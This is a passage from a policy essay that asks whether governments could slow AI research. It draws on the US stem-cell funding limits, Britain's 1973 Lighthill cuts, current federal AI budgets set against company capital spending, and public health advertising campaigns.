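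The new state money also moved research within the country. From about 2007, output grew quickly in the states that had started funding early and shrank in those that never did. California ended up with 30 percent of American papers in the field and Massachusetts with 12 percent. Some states restricted the research, and Louisiana banned the destruction of embryos for any purpose, but most of these states had done little of the research before.

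Some of the private money paid for duplicate equipment instead of research. Several Harvard professors kept a second laboratory for embryonic stem-cell work, separate from their federally funded one. If a scientist raises $3 million and a duplicate laboratory costs $1 million to equip, a third of the donation buys things the university already has.

Scientists could also work with colleagues in countries such as Britain, Israel and Singapore, where governments allowed the research under licence or encouraged it. About 41 percent of American papers on human embryonic stem cells had foreign co-authors, according to Moon and Cho, compared with 23 percent of those on RNA interference. The share was 70 percent for papers on making new stem-cell lines, and from 2002 to 2005 only one such paper came from Americans working without foreign partners. Vakili and colleagues cite interviewees in China,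 India and Brazil who said that American reluctance gave their countries a real chance to compete.

Countries that restricted the research by law, rather than by withholding money, lost far more of it. Vakili and colleagues grouped ten countries with tight restrictions, including Germany, Italy and Japan. These produced 28 percent of other stem-cell papers but only 11 percent of those on human embryonic stem cells, about 60 percent less than expected. Culture may explain some of this, since countries where people dislike embryo research are likely both to restrict it and to do less of it, but the difference from the United States is large. German law prohibited making new lines and allowed scientists to import only lines made before 2002, a cut-off later moved to May 2007 (*Globalization of Stem Cell Science*). Oliver Brüstle, a stem-cell scientist in Bonn, told Russo (2005), in *Follow the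 Money*, that he thought every day about taking his work elsewhere.

Despite displacement, the American policy kept taxpayers from paying for the destruction of embryos, but it did badly as a way to prevent that destruction. By 2012, Löser and colleagues had records of nearly 1,600 stem-cell lines from around the world. A government that fears an AI catastrophe has to care whether the research happens at all, since the danger is the same whoever pays for it.

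Furman and colleagues expect scientists to get around a funding limit most easily when their field is exciting, other funders are available and they disagree with the reason for the limit. AI is at least as exciting a field as stem-cell research was, other funders are at least as available, and many AI researchers disagree with the reasons for limiting it.

### Companies and scientists who held back

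The policy put no limits on companies, but it may have discouraged them. *Public Research, Technology Licensing, and IP Commercialization* (Huang and Jong, 2014) tracked 633 commercial projects to develop cell therapies (treatments that put living cells into patients) and 868 deals between universities and companies. After 2001, American companies started fewer projects relative to foreign ones, and more of their projects failed. Universiteit Leiden's *How public money for science leads to new medicines*, a summary of the later published version, adds that the number of new American projects rose quickly once Obama lifted the limits.

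Huang and Jong's explanation is that companies depend on university research for ideas, trained staff and help when a project runs into trouble. If managers expect that research to decline, they invest elsewhere. A count of papers wouldn't capture this lost investment, which could be large even where the scientific loss was small.

The policy seems too narrow to have had such a large effect, though. Embryonic cells were a small part of cell therapy, and in 2012, after the repeal, they received only about a tenth of the NIH's stem-cell money. The early 2000s were also a bad time for American biotechnology. Two of the best-known companies in the field, Advanced Tissue Sciences and Organogenesis, went bankrupt in 2002, and they sold skin substitutes that did not involve embryos. Comparing American with foreign companies corrects for this only if the slump hit both equally. The policy probably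 discouraged some investment, but it is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

There is also direct evidence, from a later episode, that scientists hold back when they can't rely on funding. In August 2010 a federal judge halted NIH funding for research on human embryonic stem cells, and an appeals court let it resume in September. Aaron Levine, a policy researcher, surveyed 370 American stem-cell scientists that November, according to Georgia Tech's *US stem cell research harmed by uncertainty* (2011). Fifty said they were delaying planned research on embryonic cells, 34 said they were moving away from it, and 44 said that uncertainty was impeding their work, as California Healthline's *Survey* reported. If no one gave more than one of these answers, about a third of the sample reported one of these effects.

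The halt lasted only a couple of weeks, but the lawsuit behind it went on until the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2013. *Policy uncertainty and the conduct of stem cell research* (2011), Levine's article on the survey, found effects on scientists who didn't use embryonic cells as well. The respondents were describing their plans and had reason to complain, so fewer may have left the field than the survey suggests. Still, the survey makes it more believable that the uncertainty of early 2001 discouraged some research before Bush announced anything.

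### What patients lost

The White House said in 2001 that stem cells might one day help treat diseases affecting about 128 million Americans. That figure says how many people were ill and nothing about how many the policy harmed. To estimate the harm one would need something like

expected loss = chance that a treatment works × delay in years × patients treated per year × healthy years each gains

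The expected loss depends on how long the policy delayed a treatment, which nobody has measured. Suppose a treatment had a 50 percent chance of working and would give 20,000 patients a year five extra years of good health each. The expected loss would be 25,000 healthy years if the policy delayed it by six months, about 4,200 if the delay was one month, and zero if private money completely filled the funding gap.

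The method that Furman and colleagues used for papers wouldn't work for treatments. They could compare American scientists with foreign ones because the policy restricted only the Americans. But a new treatment eventually reaches patients in many countries, so a delay in American research would hurt Swedish patients too, leaving no unaffected group for comparison. Treatments also take much longer than papers. A study begun in 2002 might be published in 2003, while a treatment based on it might reach patients in the 2020s, after hundreds of other decisions had sped it up or slowed it down.

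The early history doesn't suggest that the limits delayed treatments for long. In January 2009, two months before the repeal, US regulators approved Geron's request to begin the first trial of a treatment made from human embryonic stem cells (Johnson and Williams 2009). Geron abandoned the trial in 2011 to save money. A more promising treatment, for type 1 diabetes, grew out of Douglas Melton's laboratory at Harvard, which had used private money to make 17 new stem-cell lines by 2004. In 2025 Vertex reported that 10 of the 12 patients who received a full dose no longer needed insulin a year later. Federal money might have sped up Melton's work, but the policy did not stop it.

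Some losses would be invisible, such as a student at a less wealthy university who chose another field in 2002 and so left no unfinished project behind. Most of these students were probably at the universities that never fully recovered.

Opponents of embryo research argue that patients lost little because better alternatives exist. The Washington Examiner's *Anti-abortion Republicans call on NIH to stop human embryonic stem cell research* reports that 23 people signed a 2026 letter telling the NIH that the research "has not yielded good results" and asking it to end all funding for it. The opponents' best evidence is induced pluripotent stem cells. Shinya Yamanaka, who first made them in Japan, wanted to avoid using embryos, so moral objections may have helped produce a valuable discovery. But he found the recipe by testing genes that matter in embryonic stem cells, and he needed earlier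 research on those cells to do so. The International Society for Stem Cell Research still considers embryonic stem cells essential. It warned in April 2026 that the NIH's registry pause could disrupt clinical research on major neurological and metabolic diseases, according to the Progress Educational Trust's *Stem cell society objects to human embryonic stem cell registry pause*.

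## Cuts to public AI funding in Britain in 1973 and in the United States today

American stem-cell scientists found other funders within a few years of Bush's limits. British AI researchers had far more trouble after 1973, when the public body that paid for most of their work lost faith in the field, and large-scale funding did not return until 1983. A similar cut in the United States today would slow AI much less. The federal government spends about $4.2 billion a year on AI research, while Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend about $740 billion in 2026 on data centres and other long-lived assets.

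### The Lighthill report

In the early 1970s British AI research depended on the Science Research Council, the main public funder of university science. The best-known group was in Edinburgh, led by the wartime codebreaker Donald Michie. In September 1971 the council's chairman, the physicist Brian Flowers, asked the mathematician James Lighthill for an outside opinion on the field. Lighthill was an expert on fluid flow who had run the government's aircraft research establishment, and he said he had no previous acquaintance with AI. He worked on his report for 39 days and charged £491.40 (Agar 2020, *What is science for?*).

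Lighthill sorted AI research into three categories:

- A, advanced automation, meaning machines for particular jobs such as reading print or translating;
- B, building robots, which he saw as a bridge between the other two;
- C, computer-based studies of the brain and nervous system.

He thought A and C had produced some useful results. Studies of factory automation had brought tangible gains, and psychology and neurology had benefited from computers, according to the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025). He was much harsher about B. If B had failed as a bridge between A and C, AI was two subjects, and the council could support one as engineering and the other as biology without funding AI for its own sake.

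Lighthill's main technical objection was the "combinatorial explosion". A program with 30 options at each step must choose among 900 possible sequences of two steps, but about 590 trillion sequences of ten. A method that works on a small problem can therefore fail completely on a slightly larger one, and a faster computer barely helps. Lighthill praised SHRDLU, a program by Terry Winograd that obeyed typed English commands to move blocks around a simulated table, but cautioned that "one swallow does not make a summer".

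In April 1973 the council published the report and four replies in one volume, the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). The computer scientist Roger Needham basically agreed with the report. Christopher Longuet-Higgins, who worked on AI at Edinburgh, thought the field's main value was in helping to explain human thought, and wanted more attention to the mind's software and less to its hardware. Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist, defended the middle category as basic research. Michie complained that Lighthill was unqualified, had hurried, and had not consulted enough experts, especially abroad. The last complaint seems a little unfair, since Lighthill thanked about 50 people, including Michie and several leading Americans, in his part of the volume, *Artificial Intelligence* (1973).

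McCarthy, the American who had named the field, rejected Lighthill's three categories in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* because he saw AI as its own science of how to solve problems, whether or not brains or factories solve them the same way. He conceded that too many AI papers only reported that a computer had done something for the first time. He and Michie also argued with Lighthill on BBC television in 1973.

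### Who lost money and who kept it

Robotics at Edinburgh suffered most. Michie's group had built Freddy, a robot with a camera and a mechanical hand that could pick parts out of a heap and assemble a toy car. The project ended for lack of money. In 1974 the university put most of its AI researchers into a new department and gave Michie a small separate unit. Edinburgh, Sussex and Essex continued AI research on a modest scale. Work that resembled computer science or psychology generally did better than work on robots, as Lighthill's categories would suggest.

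Some researchers left Britain. Geoffrey Hinton, who earned his doctorate at Edinburgh in 1978, had trouble finding money in Britain for research on neural networks and moved to California. In 2024 he shared a Nobel Prize for that line of research. Lighthill was at most partly to blame for his departure, because most AI researchers at the time also doubted the value of neural networks.

A note to an online edition of the *Lighthill Report* describes a loss of confidence that lasted almost a decade. In 1982 the council's successor received a new review of the field, which recommended a "significant upgrading" of Edinburgh's staff and facilities. Needham, who co-wrote the review, had agreed with Lighthill nine years earlier. In 1983 the government began the Alvey programme, a five-year plan to spend £350 million on advanced computing, £200 million of it public money. The programme included AI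 under the name "intelligent knowledge-based systems". Ministers were worried about Japan, which had started a large AI computer project in 1982.

### How much one report could do

Agar gives two reasons to doubt that Lighthill's report caused the collapse, as histories of AI often claim. First, the council had steered Lighthill toward a view before he wrote the report, so it was less independent than it appeared. Second, Lighthill had argued throughout his career that the best research is closely tied to practical problems, so anyone who knew his record could have predicted his view of a field that studied intelligence for its own sake.

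According to *Lighthill 17 years on end of a shotgun divorce*, the council's own computing committee had also produced an official policy review of the field by June 1972, and Flowers obtained Lighthill's report privately as a supplement. Other university departments resented Edinburgh's publicity and its freedom from heavy teaching, and the group's leaders had fallen out with each other. Lighthill, who was not a neutral judge, later claimed that his report helped AI at Edinburgh to "flourish" by sidelining Michie.

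So British AI would probably have lost some money even without Lighthill's report. But the report gave sceptics a famous scientist to quote, and researchers had few other funders to turn to. Nobody seems to have counted British AI papers before and after 1973, as Furman and colleagues did for stem-cell papers, so the size of the loss is unknown.

### The American cuts

The United States had already cut most of its funding for one branch of AI, machine translation. By the mid-1960s the government had spent about $20 million on it, mostly for translation from Russian. In 1966 a panel of the National Academy of Sciences, the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), reported that machines were slower and less accurate than human translators and cost about twice as much. Federal funding then nearly disappeared for a decade or more. Some of the work continued elsewhere. The European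 Commission bought the American system Systran in 1976, and by 1977 a group in Montreal had a program translating Canadian weather forecasts. The US Air Force kept using machine translation throughout.

In 1969 Congress told the Defense Department to fund only research with a direct relationship to a military function. The Pentagon's research agency then moved money away from open-ended AI projects. In 1976 it ended a five-year, $15 million programme on understanding speech, even though a Carnegie Mellon system had met the target of handling about 1,000 words. The agency returned to AI on a large scale in 1983, partly because of the same Japanese project that worried the British.

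These funders cut AI because it had disappointed them, not because they thought it was dangerous, although people were already discussing the dangers. *The 'artificial intelligentsia' and its discontents* (Powell, 2023) describes a 1972 meeting at Lake Como where ten researchers, including Michie and McCarthy, debated the social implications of machine intelligence.

The reason for a cut affects how well it slows research. When a respected funder abandons a field because it isn't producing results, other funders are likely to stay away too. If a government stopped funding AI because the technology was becoming too powerful, investors might well conclude that AI was about to become very profitable. Other funders would therefore probably replace more of the lost money than the history of the 1970s suggests.

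### Public and private money in 2026

AI work also depends far less on public money today than it did in 1973. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, reported that for 2026 Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital spending, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, for a total of up to about $740 billion. Chang (2026), in *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*, reported a similar total of more than $720 billion, nearly three times that of two years earlier.

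The federal AI research budget was about $4.2 billion in 2025, according to the *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026) from NITRD, the programme that coordinates federal computing research. The four companies' planned annual capital spending is about 176 times as large.

Capital spending isn't research spending. Most of the money buys chips and buildings that will serve customers, and some of Amazon's goes to warehouses. On the other side, the federal total leaves out classified programmes, as Federal Budget IQ's *Federal AI and IT Research and Development Spending Analysis* points out. Suppose that only 5 percent of the companies' capital spending, or $37 billion, supports AI research. The federal share of the combined total would then be

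4.2 ÷ (4.2 + 37) ≈ 10 percent

If the US government withdrew all its money and nobody replaced it, research would fall by about 10 percent. The federal share would be even smaller if the total included the salaries of the companies' researchers. In Britain in 1973, the government's share was probably close to 100 percent.

The government could have kept a larger share. In 2021 a national commission recommended raising federal spending on AI research to $32 billion a year, but the think tank SCSP (2024) noted that actual spending remained far below that. Even $32 billion would be less than 5 percent of the four companies' capital spending.

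### What a cut would hit

The federal money pays for different things from the companies' money. This table adds the projects that agencies classify mainly as AI to the AI portion of their other computing research:

| Agency | 2025 estimate, $ million | 2026 request, $ million | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 1,265 | 748 | −41% |
| National Science Foundation (NSF) | 890 | 517 | −42% |
| Defense Department | 855 | 636 | −26% |
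| Energy Department | 646 | 531 | −18% |
| All others | 536 | 391 | −27% |
| Total | 4,191 | 2,823 | −33% |

The largest item is medical research. If the US government withdrew all its AI funding because it feared superintelligence, about 30 percent of the cut would fall on the NIH, where researchers mostly use AI to study disease. Sparing the NIH would leave even less to cut.

University computer science would suffer next. Cutting its grants would do little to stop the largest training runs directly, but it would reduce the supply of trained researchers. If half of the NSF's $890 million went to doctoral students, at $100,000 a year each including tuition and overheads, it would support about 4,450 students. With five-year degrees, about 890 would finish each year. MIRI counts about 5,000 technical staff at the top AI companies, so losing those graduates could eventually matter, though companies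 could pay for students themselves or recruit abroad.

Funding cuts might shrink safety research proportionally more than the research that makes AI more capable. Companies have a stronger commercial reason to pay for more capable models than for tests that might delay a release. If the government funded 20 percent of safety research and 5 percent of capability research, withdrawing all of its money would shrink safety research by four times as large a percentage. The government would also lose some of its own expertise. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses a centre that tests companies' models for dangerous abilities, had about $56 million for AI research in 2025.

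Scientific uses of AI also depend on public research that isn't budgeted as AI. Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, on roughly 170,000 structures from a public database that scientists had been filling since 1971. A company would need much longer to reproduce those fifty years of laboratory measurements than to buy more chips, which takes months.

### The US science budgets of 2025 and 2026

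The Trump administration has tried to cut science funding while promoting AI. A White House memo put AI and quantum computing at the top of its research priorities for 2027, according to Axios' *AI and quantum lead White House research priorities* (2025). Yet the administration's 2026 budget request would have cut AI research funding by a third, mainly by cutting the budgets of the agencies that pay for it. NITRD attributes the decrease partly to actual spending tending to exceed requests and partly to savings and efficiency.

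Congress refused most of the cuts. The administration's 2026 budget request included $3.9 billion for the NSF, and Congress provided $8.75 billion, according to ASME's *Trump Administration FY 2027 Budget Request Reiterates Proposals for Research Cuts*. That was about 3 percent less than in 2025. So federal spending on AI research in 2026 was probably much closer to the previous year's $4.2 billion than to the $2.8 billion requested. For 2027, the administration again asked for about $4 billion for the NSF.

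Researchers still lost money, because agencies cancelled grants they had already approved. ITIF's *How NIH-Funded Science Supports US Biopharmaceutical Innovation* (2025) reports more than 2,100 terminated NIH grants, worth about $9.5 billion, by May 2025. The Brennan Center gives a lower figure of just over $3 billion cut or frozen at the NIH and NSF together during 2025. The larger number may include money scientists had already spent. Most of these grants had little to do with AI, but they probably included some AI projects, since the two agencies fund about half of federal AI research. The NSF also halved its usual number of new graduate fellowships to 1,000 in April 2025, then added 500 in June.

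Some of the planned spending favours AI at the expense of other science. In January 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told Congress that overall research funding would fall in 2027 but that the government would spend $5 billion on AI in science, Scientific American reported. The 2027 request includes $1.2 billion for AI supercomputers and a 10 percent cut to nondefence research, according to *The White House just proposed $1.5 trillion for Defense funding* (Buntz, 2026). The administration wanted more AI but still asked for less money for AI research, which suggests how indiscriminate a funding withdrawal meant to slow AI could be.

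### What cuts to public science cost

The proposed NIH cut led the economists Pierre Azoulay, Matthew Clancy, Danielle Li and Bhaven Sampat (2025) to ask which drugs a smaller NIH would have put at risk. MIT News describes their method in *How federal research support has helped create life-changing medicines*. The NIH ranks grant applications, so the economists could identify the lowest-ranked 40 percent of the grants it funded between 1980 and 2007. They searched for research from those grants in the patents of 557 small-molecule drugs, mostly pills, that US regulators approved from 2000 to 2023.

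They found that 51.4 percent of the drugs had a patent citing at least one study from the bottom 40 percent, but a citation doesn't mean that the drug depended on the study. For 11.7 percent of the drugs, at least a quarter of the citations were to such research. Only 14 drugs, or 2.5 percent, had a direct link to one of the low-ranked grants.

The 51.4 percent may mostly reflect how many studies each patent cites. About 59 percent of the drugs cited any NIH research at all. If each of those cited just four NIH studies, and each study had a 40 percent chance of coming from a low-ranked grant, the chance of at least one match would be

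1 − 0.6⁴ ≈ 87 percent

and 87 percent of 59 percent is about 51 percent. The direct links are perhaps more informative. Of the 40 drugs with a direct link to any NIH grant, 14 were linked to a low-ranked one, or 35 percent. Low-ranked grants were therefore almost as likely to lead to a drug as others, which suggests that an agency can't make a large cut harmless by dropping its worst-scoring projects. The true loss could also be larger than any of these figures, because the study leaves out vaccines and other biological drugs, and research that influenced a drug only indirectly.

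A second method measures returns across the whole economy. In *The Returns to Government R&D*, Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023) reviewed every major postwar change in research appropriations at five federal agencies, selected those that didn't seem to be responses to the state of the economy, and tracked productivity afterwards, using data from 1948 to 2021. Productivity rose gradually after increases in nondefence research funding, with the clearest effects 8 to 15 years later. They estimate that this funding had an average return of 140 to 210 percent. The results for defence research were inconclusive.

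A return that high is easier to understand from its parts. The accumulated stock of nondefence public research averaged 3.9 percent of GDP. In their main estimates, increasing that stock by 1 percent directly raises business output by about 0.06 percent. So

return ≈ 0.06 ÷ 0.039 ≈ 1.5

or about $1.50 of additional output a year for each dollar of research, once the effect has arrived and for as long as the knowledge remains useful.

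At these rates, withdrawing one year's $3.3 billion of nondefence AI research would eventually cost the economy about $5 billion to $7 billion a year. This estimate is rough because much of the historical variation came from NASA and the NIH, and public AI grants may have a different effect. They may add less because companies already spend so much in the field, or more because companies seldom pay for basic research that their competitors can use. The long delay makes such cuts tempting, because the politicians who save the money will usually have left office before anyone notices the loss.

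This cut would add very little safety, because it leaves the companies' largest training runs almost untouched. That objection holds even for someone who believes that AI could kill everyone and therefore considers $7 billion a year a small cost.

### Contracts, tax relief, land and power

One reply is that governments also help AI companies by buying their products, taxing them lightly and giving them access to land and electricity, and that withdrawing this help might hurt them more than cutting research grants.

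Federal AI contracts are growing fast. In *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*, Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026) counted 1,743 new federal contracts from September 2023 to March 2026 that mentioned AI. The government had committed $7.2 billion to them, and they could eventually be worth $91.8 billion, nearly all of it from the Defense Department. That commitment averages about $2.9 billion a year, less than the federal AI research budget, and some of it goes to consultants and defence contractors instead of the companies that build frontier models.

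Early in 2026 Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. The defence secretary then labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which Denford and colleagues say effectively ended its work for the federal government. Its research evidently didn't stop, since METR found in November that its models were improving faster than before. A company that relied on the Pentagon for half its sales would have fared much worse.

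Tax relief is worth more than federal funding for AI research. A 2025 law lets American companies deduct the full cost of equipment such as chips in the year they buy it. If they would otherwise spread the deduction evenly over five years, and money a year from now is worth 8 percent less to them, the immediate deduction is worth about 2.9 percent of the purchase price at the 21 percent corporate tax rate. On $500 billion of equipment, that is about $14 billion, more than three times the federal AI research budget. But ending the relief would make chips only about 3 percent more expensive in effect, which seems unlikely to discourage companies that have nearly tripled their capital spending in two years.

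Control over land and power gives governments much more leverage, because a data centre can't run without electricity. The US Energy Department could withdraw the four federal sites it chose in 2025 for AI data centres. But most data centres are on private land, and states and regional grid operators make many of the decisions about their power supply. If a state refused a connection, the project might just move to a neighbouring state, and some companies can generate their own electricity.

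The reply is therefore right about electricity, partly right about tax relief and weak on contracts. Refusing electricity to data centres is closer to restricting computing than to cutting funding, and it would also affect the hospitals, banks and other customers that use the centres for ordinary work.

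## Government campaigns to change public opinion

The US government pays for perhaps a tenth of AI research, so it can't slow the field much by cutting that funding. It could still try to turn voters, investors and researchers against the work, for example by paying for advertisements. Politicians such as Sanders and Casar warn about superintelligence, but no government is known to be running a campaign of this kind.

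Advocacy groups and companies run the existing campaigns. ControlAI published the letter in which British MPs and peers asked for a ban. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's petition, *AI companies must stop putting people at risk*, is about products already on sale. It cites chatbots that produced self-harm content or helped users plan school shootings. Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict AI rules, started in 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president.

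### A US bill to inform the public

The closest thing to a government campaign is a bill in the U.S. Congress, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Awareness and Education Campaign Act* (2025). Todd Young, a Republican from Indiana, introduced it in the Senate in May 2025 with one other Republican and two Democrats. In January 2026 a Democrat and a Republican from California introduced a House version, which Rep. Nanette Barragán's office described in *Reps. Barragán, Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Improve Public Understanding and Trust* (2026).

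The bill would give the Commerce Department 180 days to start a campaign on television, radio and the internet. The campaign would teach people where they already encounter AI, how to spot deepfakes, what legal rights they have and how to find jobs in the field. It would also warn older people about scams. The bill's list of topics does not include superintelligence or loss of control.

The sponsors want people to use AI with more confidence. *Kelly, Colleagues Introduce Legislation to Raise Awareness, Boost Public Trust*, from Sen. Mark Kelly's office, gives "boost public trust" as one of the bill's purposes. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, which opposes the Sanders bill, endorsed this one. If the campaign worked, it would probably speed up AI adoption.

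The campaign might not do much either way, because the bill authorises no new money and the campaign would end after five years. A Senate committee sent an earlier version to the full Senate in December 2024, but that Congress ended about two weeks later. LegiList, a website that tracks legislation, showed the current House bill in committee in May 2026 and the Senate bill still in committee in June. Both will lapse in January unless Congress acts very quickly.

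### The anti-drug campaign

The US government has run far more expensive campaigns against other things. Congress appropriated over $1.2 billion for the National Youth Anti-Drug Media Campaign between 1998 and 2004, according to *ONDCP Media Campaign* (2006), a review by Congress's auditors, the GAO. The campaign's advertisements told children and teenagers how to refuse drugs, what they could do instead and how drugs would harm them. From late 2002, the campaign focused on the harms of marijuana.

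Hornik and Jacobsohn (2009), in *The Best Laid Plans*, summarise the evaluation Congress had ordered. Interviewers visited a nationally representative sample of young people aged 9 to 18 four times between 1999 and 2004, starting with 8,117 and ending with 5,126. They used a touch screen and headphones so that nobody in the room would hear the respondents' answers about drugs. The evaluators played recent advertisements, asked how often the respondents had seen them, and checked whether those who had seen more were less likely to use marijuana or intend to. Most of the analysis covered respondents who hadn't started using marijuana.

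More than 94 percent of respondents recalled at least one anti-drug message a month, and the typical respondent recalled two or three a week. But marijuana use was the same in 2004 as in 2000, and it didn't vary with how many advertisements people had seen. The anti-drug campaign would still count as a success by audience reach, which the awareness bill lists as the first measure of success for its own campaign.

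Some results suggest that the National Youth Anti-Drug Media Campaign backfired. Among young people who saw fewer than four advertisements a month, 82.3 percent said at the next interview that they definitely wouldn't use marijuana, compared with 78.4 percent of those who saw 12 or more. *Effects of the National Youth Anti-Drug Media Campaign on youths* (Hornik, Jacobsohn and colleagues, 2008) also found that young people who saw more advertisements were slightly more likely to start using marijuana between the third and fourth interviews.

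The evidence that the advertisements did harm is weaker than the evidence that they failed. The link between remembering more advertisements and starting to use drugs was barely distinguishable from chance. The advertisements also ran nationwide, so the evaluators had no comparison group of teenagers who couldn't have seen them. Teenagers who remembered many advertisements may have differed from the others in ways the evaluators couldn't adjust for, such as having friends who talked about drugs. But these differences are very unlikely to have hidden a large benefit.

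Hornik and Jacobsohn suggest that the campaign added little to what teenagers already heard from schools and parents, since one or two advertisements a week take up about a minute. They also suggest that the many warnings may have led teenagers to think their friends were using marijuana. Congress cut the campaign's budget to $60 million for 2008, less than half of what the White House had requested, and GAO reports that its review of the campaign was one reason for the cut.

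### The anti-smoking campaign

*Tips From Former Smokers* did much better. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, launched it in March 2012 with advertisements in which real people described what smoking had done to them. For *Effect of the first federally funded US antismoking national media campaign*, McAfee, Davis and colleagues (2013) surveyed 3,051 smokers before and after the first three months. The share who had recently tried to quit rose from 31.1 to 34.8 percent.

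A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the advertisements from the effects of anything else that changed that spring. Murphy-Hoefer, Davis and colleagues (2020), in *Association Between the Tips From Former Smokers Campaign and Smoking Cessation*, therefore compared television markets that got more advertising with markets that got less, using surveys of 9,653 smokers from 2012 to 2018. They estimate that an average amount of advertising raised the share of smokers who tried to quit in a given three months by 3.9 percentage points. In a 2013 experiment, the CDC tripled the advertising in 67 randomly chosen television markets out of 190. About 39 percent of smokers in those markets tried to quit, compared with about 35 percent in the other markets.

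Most attempts to quit fail. Murphy-Hoefer and colleagues found that 7.2 percent of the people who tried were still not smoking six months later, and they assumed from other research that 15.3 percent of those would start again. So the share of all smokers whom the campaign got to quit for at least a year, in a typical three months on the air, was

0.039 × 0.072 × (1 − 0.153) ≈ 0.0024

or about one smoker in 420. Over seven years that came to about a million people. The number of American smokers fell by about eight million in that time, so even a successful campaign was probably a modest part of the story, alongside taxes, smoking bans and vaping.

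The estimates are somewhat suspect because smokers reported their own attempts to quit and most of the researchers worked at the CDC, which ran the campaign. McAfee and colleagues estimated that 220,000 people had stopped smoking by the follow-up survey because of the 2012 advertisements. The later study's estimate was about 104,000 people who stayed off cigarettes for a year. But even a tenth of the later figure would be a good result for three months of advertising.

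The advertisements also had to keep running. Calls to the free quit-smoking telephone line rose while the advertisements aired and dropped when they stopped, according to CBS News' *The quit‑smoking ads that helped millions are ending*. The campaign was due to end in September 2025, after the Trump administration cut the office behind it. Fortune (2026) reported that 9 percent of adults smoked in 2025, a record low, though that figure is weak evidence of what will happen without the advertisements.

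### Why one worked and the other didn't

The amount of advertising doesn't explain the difference. The anti-drug campaign planned for each young person to see about two and a half advertisements a week, while average exposure to Tips works out to about one a week.

The campaigns' different audiences probably explain more. About two thirds of American smokers say they want to quit, so Tips encouraged people to do something they already wanted to do. The anti-drug campaign mostly addressed teenagers who didn't use marijuana. More than four fifths of them were already sure they wouldn't, so the campaign could persuade few others and might have made some less sure.

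Each Tips advertisement also ended with a phone number that smokers could call to get a coach and, in many states, free nicotine patches. CBS News reports that experts credit this pairing of advertising and practical help for the campaign's success. It also helped that cigarette companies couldn't respond on television, because Congress had banned their broadcast advertisements from 1971. AI companies can advertise on television, and they have more money than the CDC.

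A campaign against AI research would have far fewer ways to influence people. It couldn't show victims of superintelligence, because there are none. Ordinary viewers don't do AI research, so those it convinced could at most write to a member of Congress or vote differently.

Researchers can quit too, and an offer of well-paid work on safety might serve the same purpose for them as the phone line. But small effects matter much less here than in public health. If one smoker in 420 quits, smoking falls by about 1/420. If one in 420 of the roughly 5,000 technical staff at the top AI companies quits, the companies lose about 12 people and hire replacements. To slow research, a campaign would have to persuade a large share of the profession, or enough voters to change the law.

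### Experiments with warnings about AI

Warnings about AI change what people say in surveys, at least for a few minutes. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three randomised online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. One group read five news headlines with opening passages about AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Other groups read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing.

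The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third, or about 7 percent of the scale's range. When participants in the third experiment answered the same question on a ten-point scale, the increase was proportionally smaller and could have been due to chance. People continued to rate present harms as more likely than existential ones.

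In Hou, Hao and colleagues' *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), 97 Americans read a longer packet of excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks. The researchers paid them $16.50 each and excluded anyone who failed a reading test. Afterwards, the readers viewed AI's effect on society more negatively and had less confidence in safety testing. The data were about 147,000 times more probable if views of AI's effect on society had changed than if they hadn't, which is overwhelming evidence of a change but doesn't show how large it was.

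The result was inconclusive for the belief that matters most for a ban, that humans might lose control of AI. The study also compared these readers only with their own answers from earlier in the same session, which averaged 38 minutes. Some may have guessed what the researchers were looking for, and the questions on safety testing were different the second time.

The main experiment in the same study randomly assigned another 718 people to read neutral articles that described AI either in human terms, as something that thinks and decides, or in mechanical terms. The wording made almost no difference. Hou and colleagues conclude that a text's content may matter more than its style.

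*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed 89 people at a book talk at Harvard in March. Their average estimate of the existential risk from AI rose from 50.5 percent before the talk to 56.9 percent after it. They had chosen to attend a talk on the subject and, on average, already thought a catastrophe about as likely as not, so the result is weak evidence of how a sceptic would respond to a television advertisement.

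Nobody seems to have followed up with these people weeks later. Experience with political advertising suggests the effects would fade. In a randomised experiment in Texas in 2006, television advertisements for the governor, Rick Perry, had a large effect on voters' preferences, but most of it was gone within about a week. A government could keep repeating its message, as the CDC did, but it would have to keep paying for it.

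### What Americans already think, and whether it matters

Americans have turned against fast AI development without a government campaign. In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026), AP-NORC reported that 64 percent of US adults held that view, including majorities of both parties, while 8 percent thought AI was developing too slowly. Wording can affect poll results, but probably not enough to change the overall picture. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (November 2026), Our World in Data compared five surveys and found this to be true in each.

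A campaign to persuade people that AI is developing too fast would mostly reach people who already agree. If it persuaded one in ten of the 36 percent who don't, the majority would grow from 64 to about 68 percent, which probably wouldn't change whether a bill passes. A campaign might do more by making people care about the issue, since someone can tell a pollster that AI is moving too fast and still vote based on the price of groceries.

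The existing majority hasn't slowed the companies down either. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37 percent in 2021 to about half in 2023 and has stayed near there. Between 2024 and 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta nearly tripled their capital spending. They might have spent even more if the public had liked AI better, but the effect can't have been large enough to notice.

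People who worry about AI still use it, and investors give more weight to sales than to surveys. Public opinion stops research when it changes the decisions of someone with power over that research, and so far that person has usually been a chief executive.

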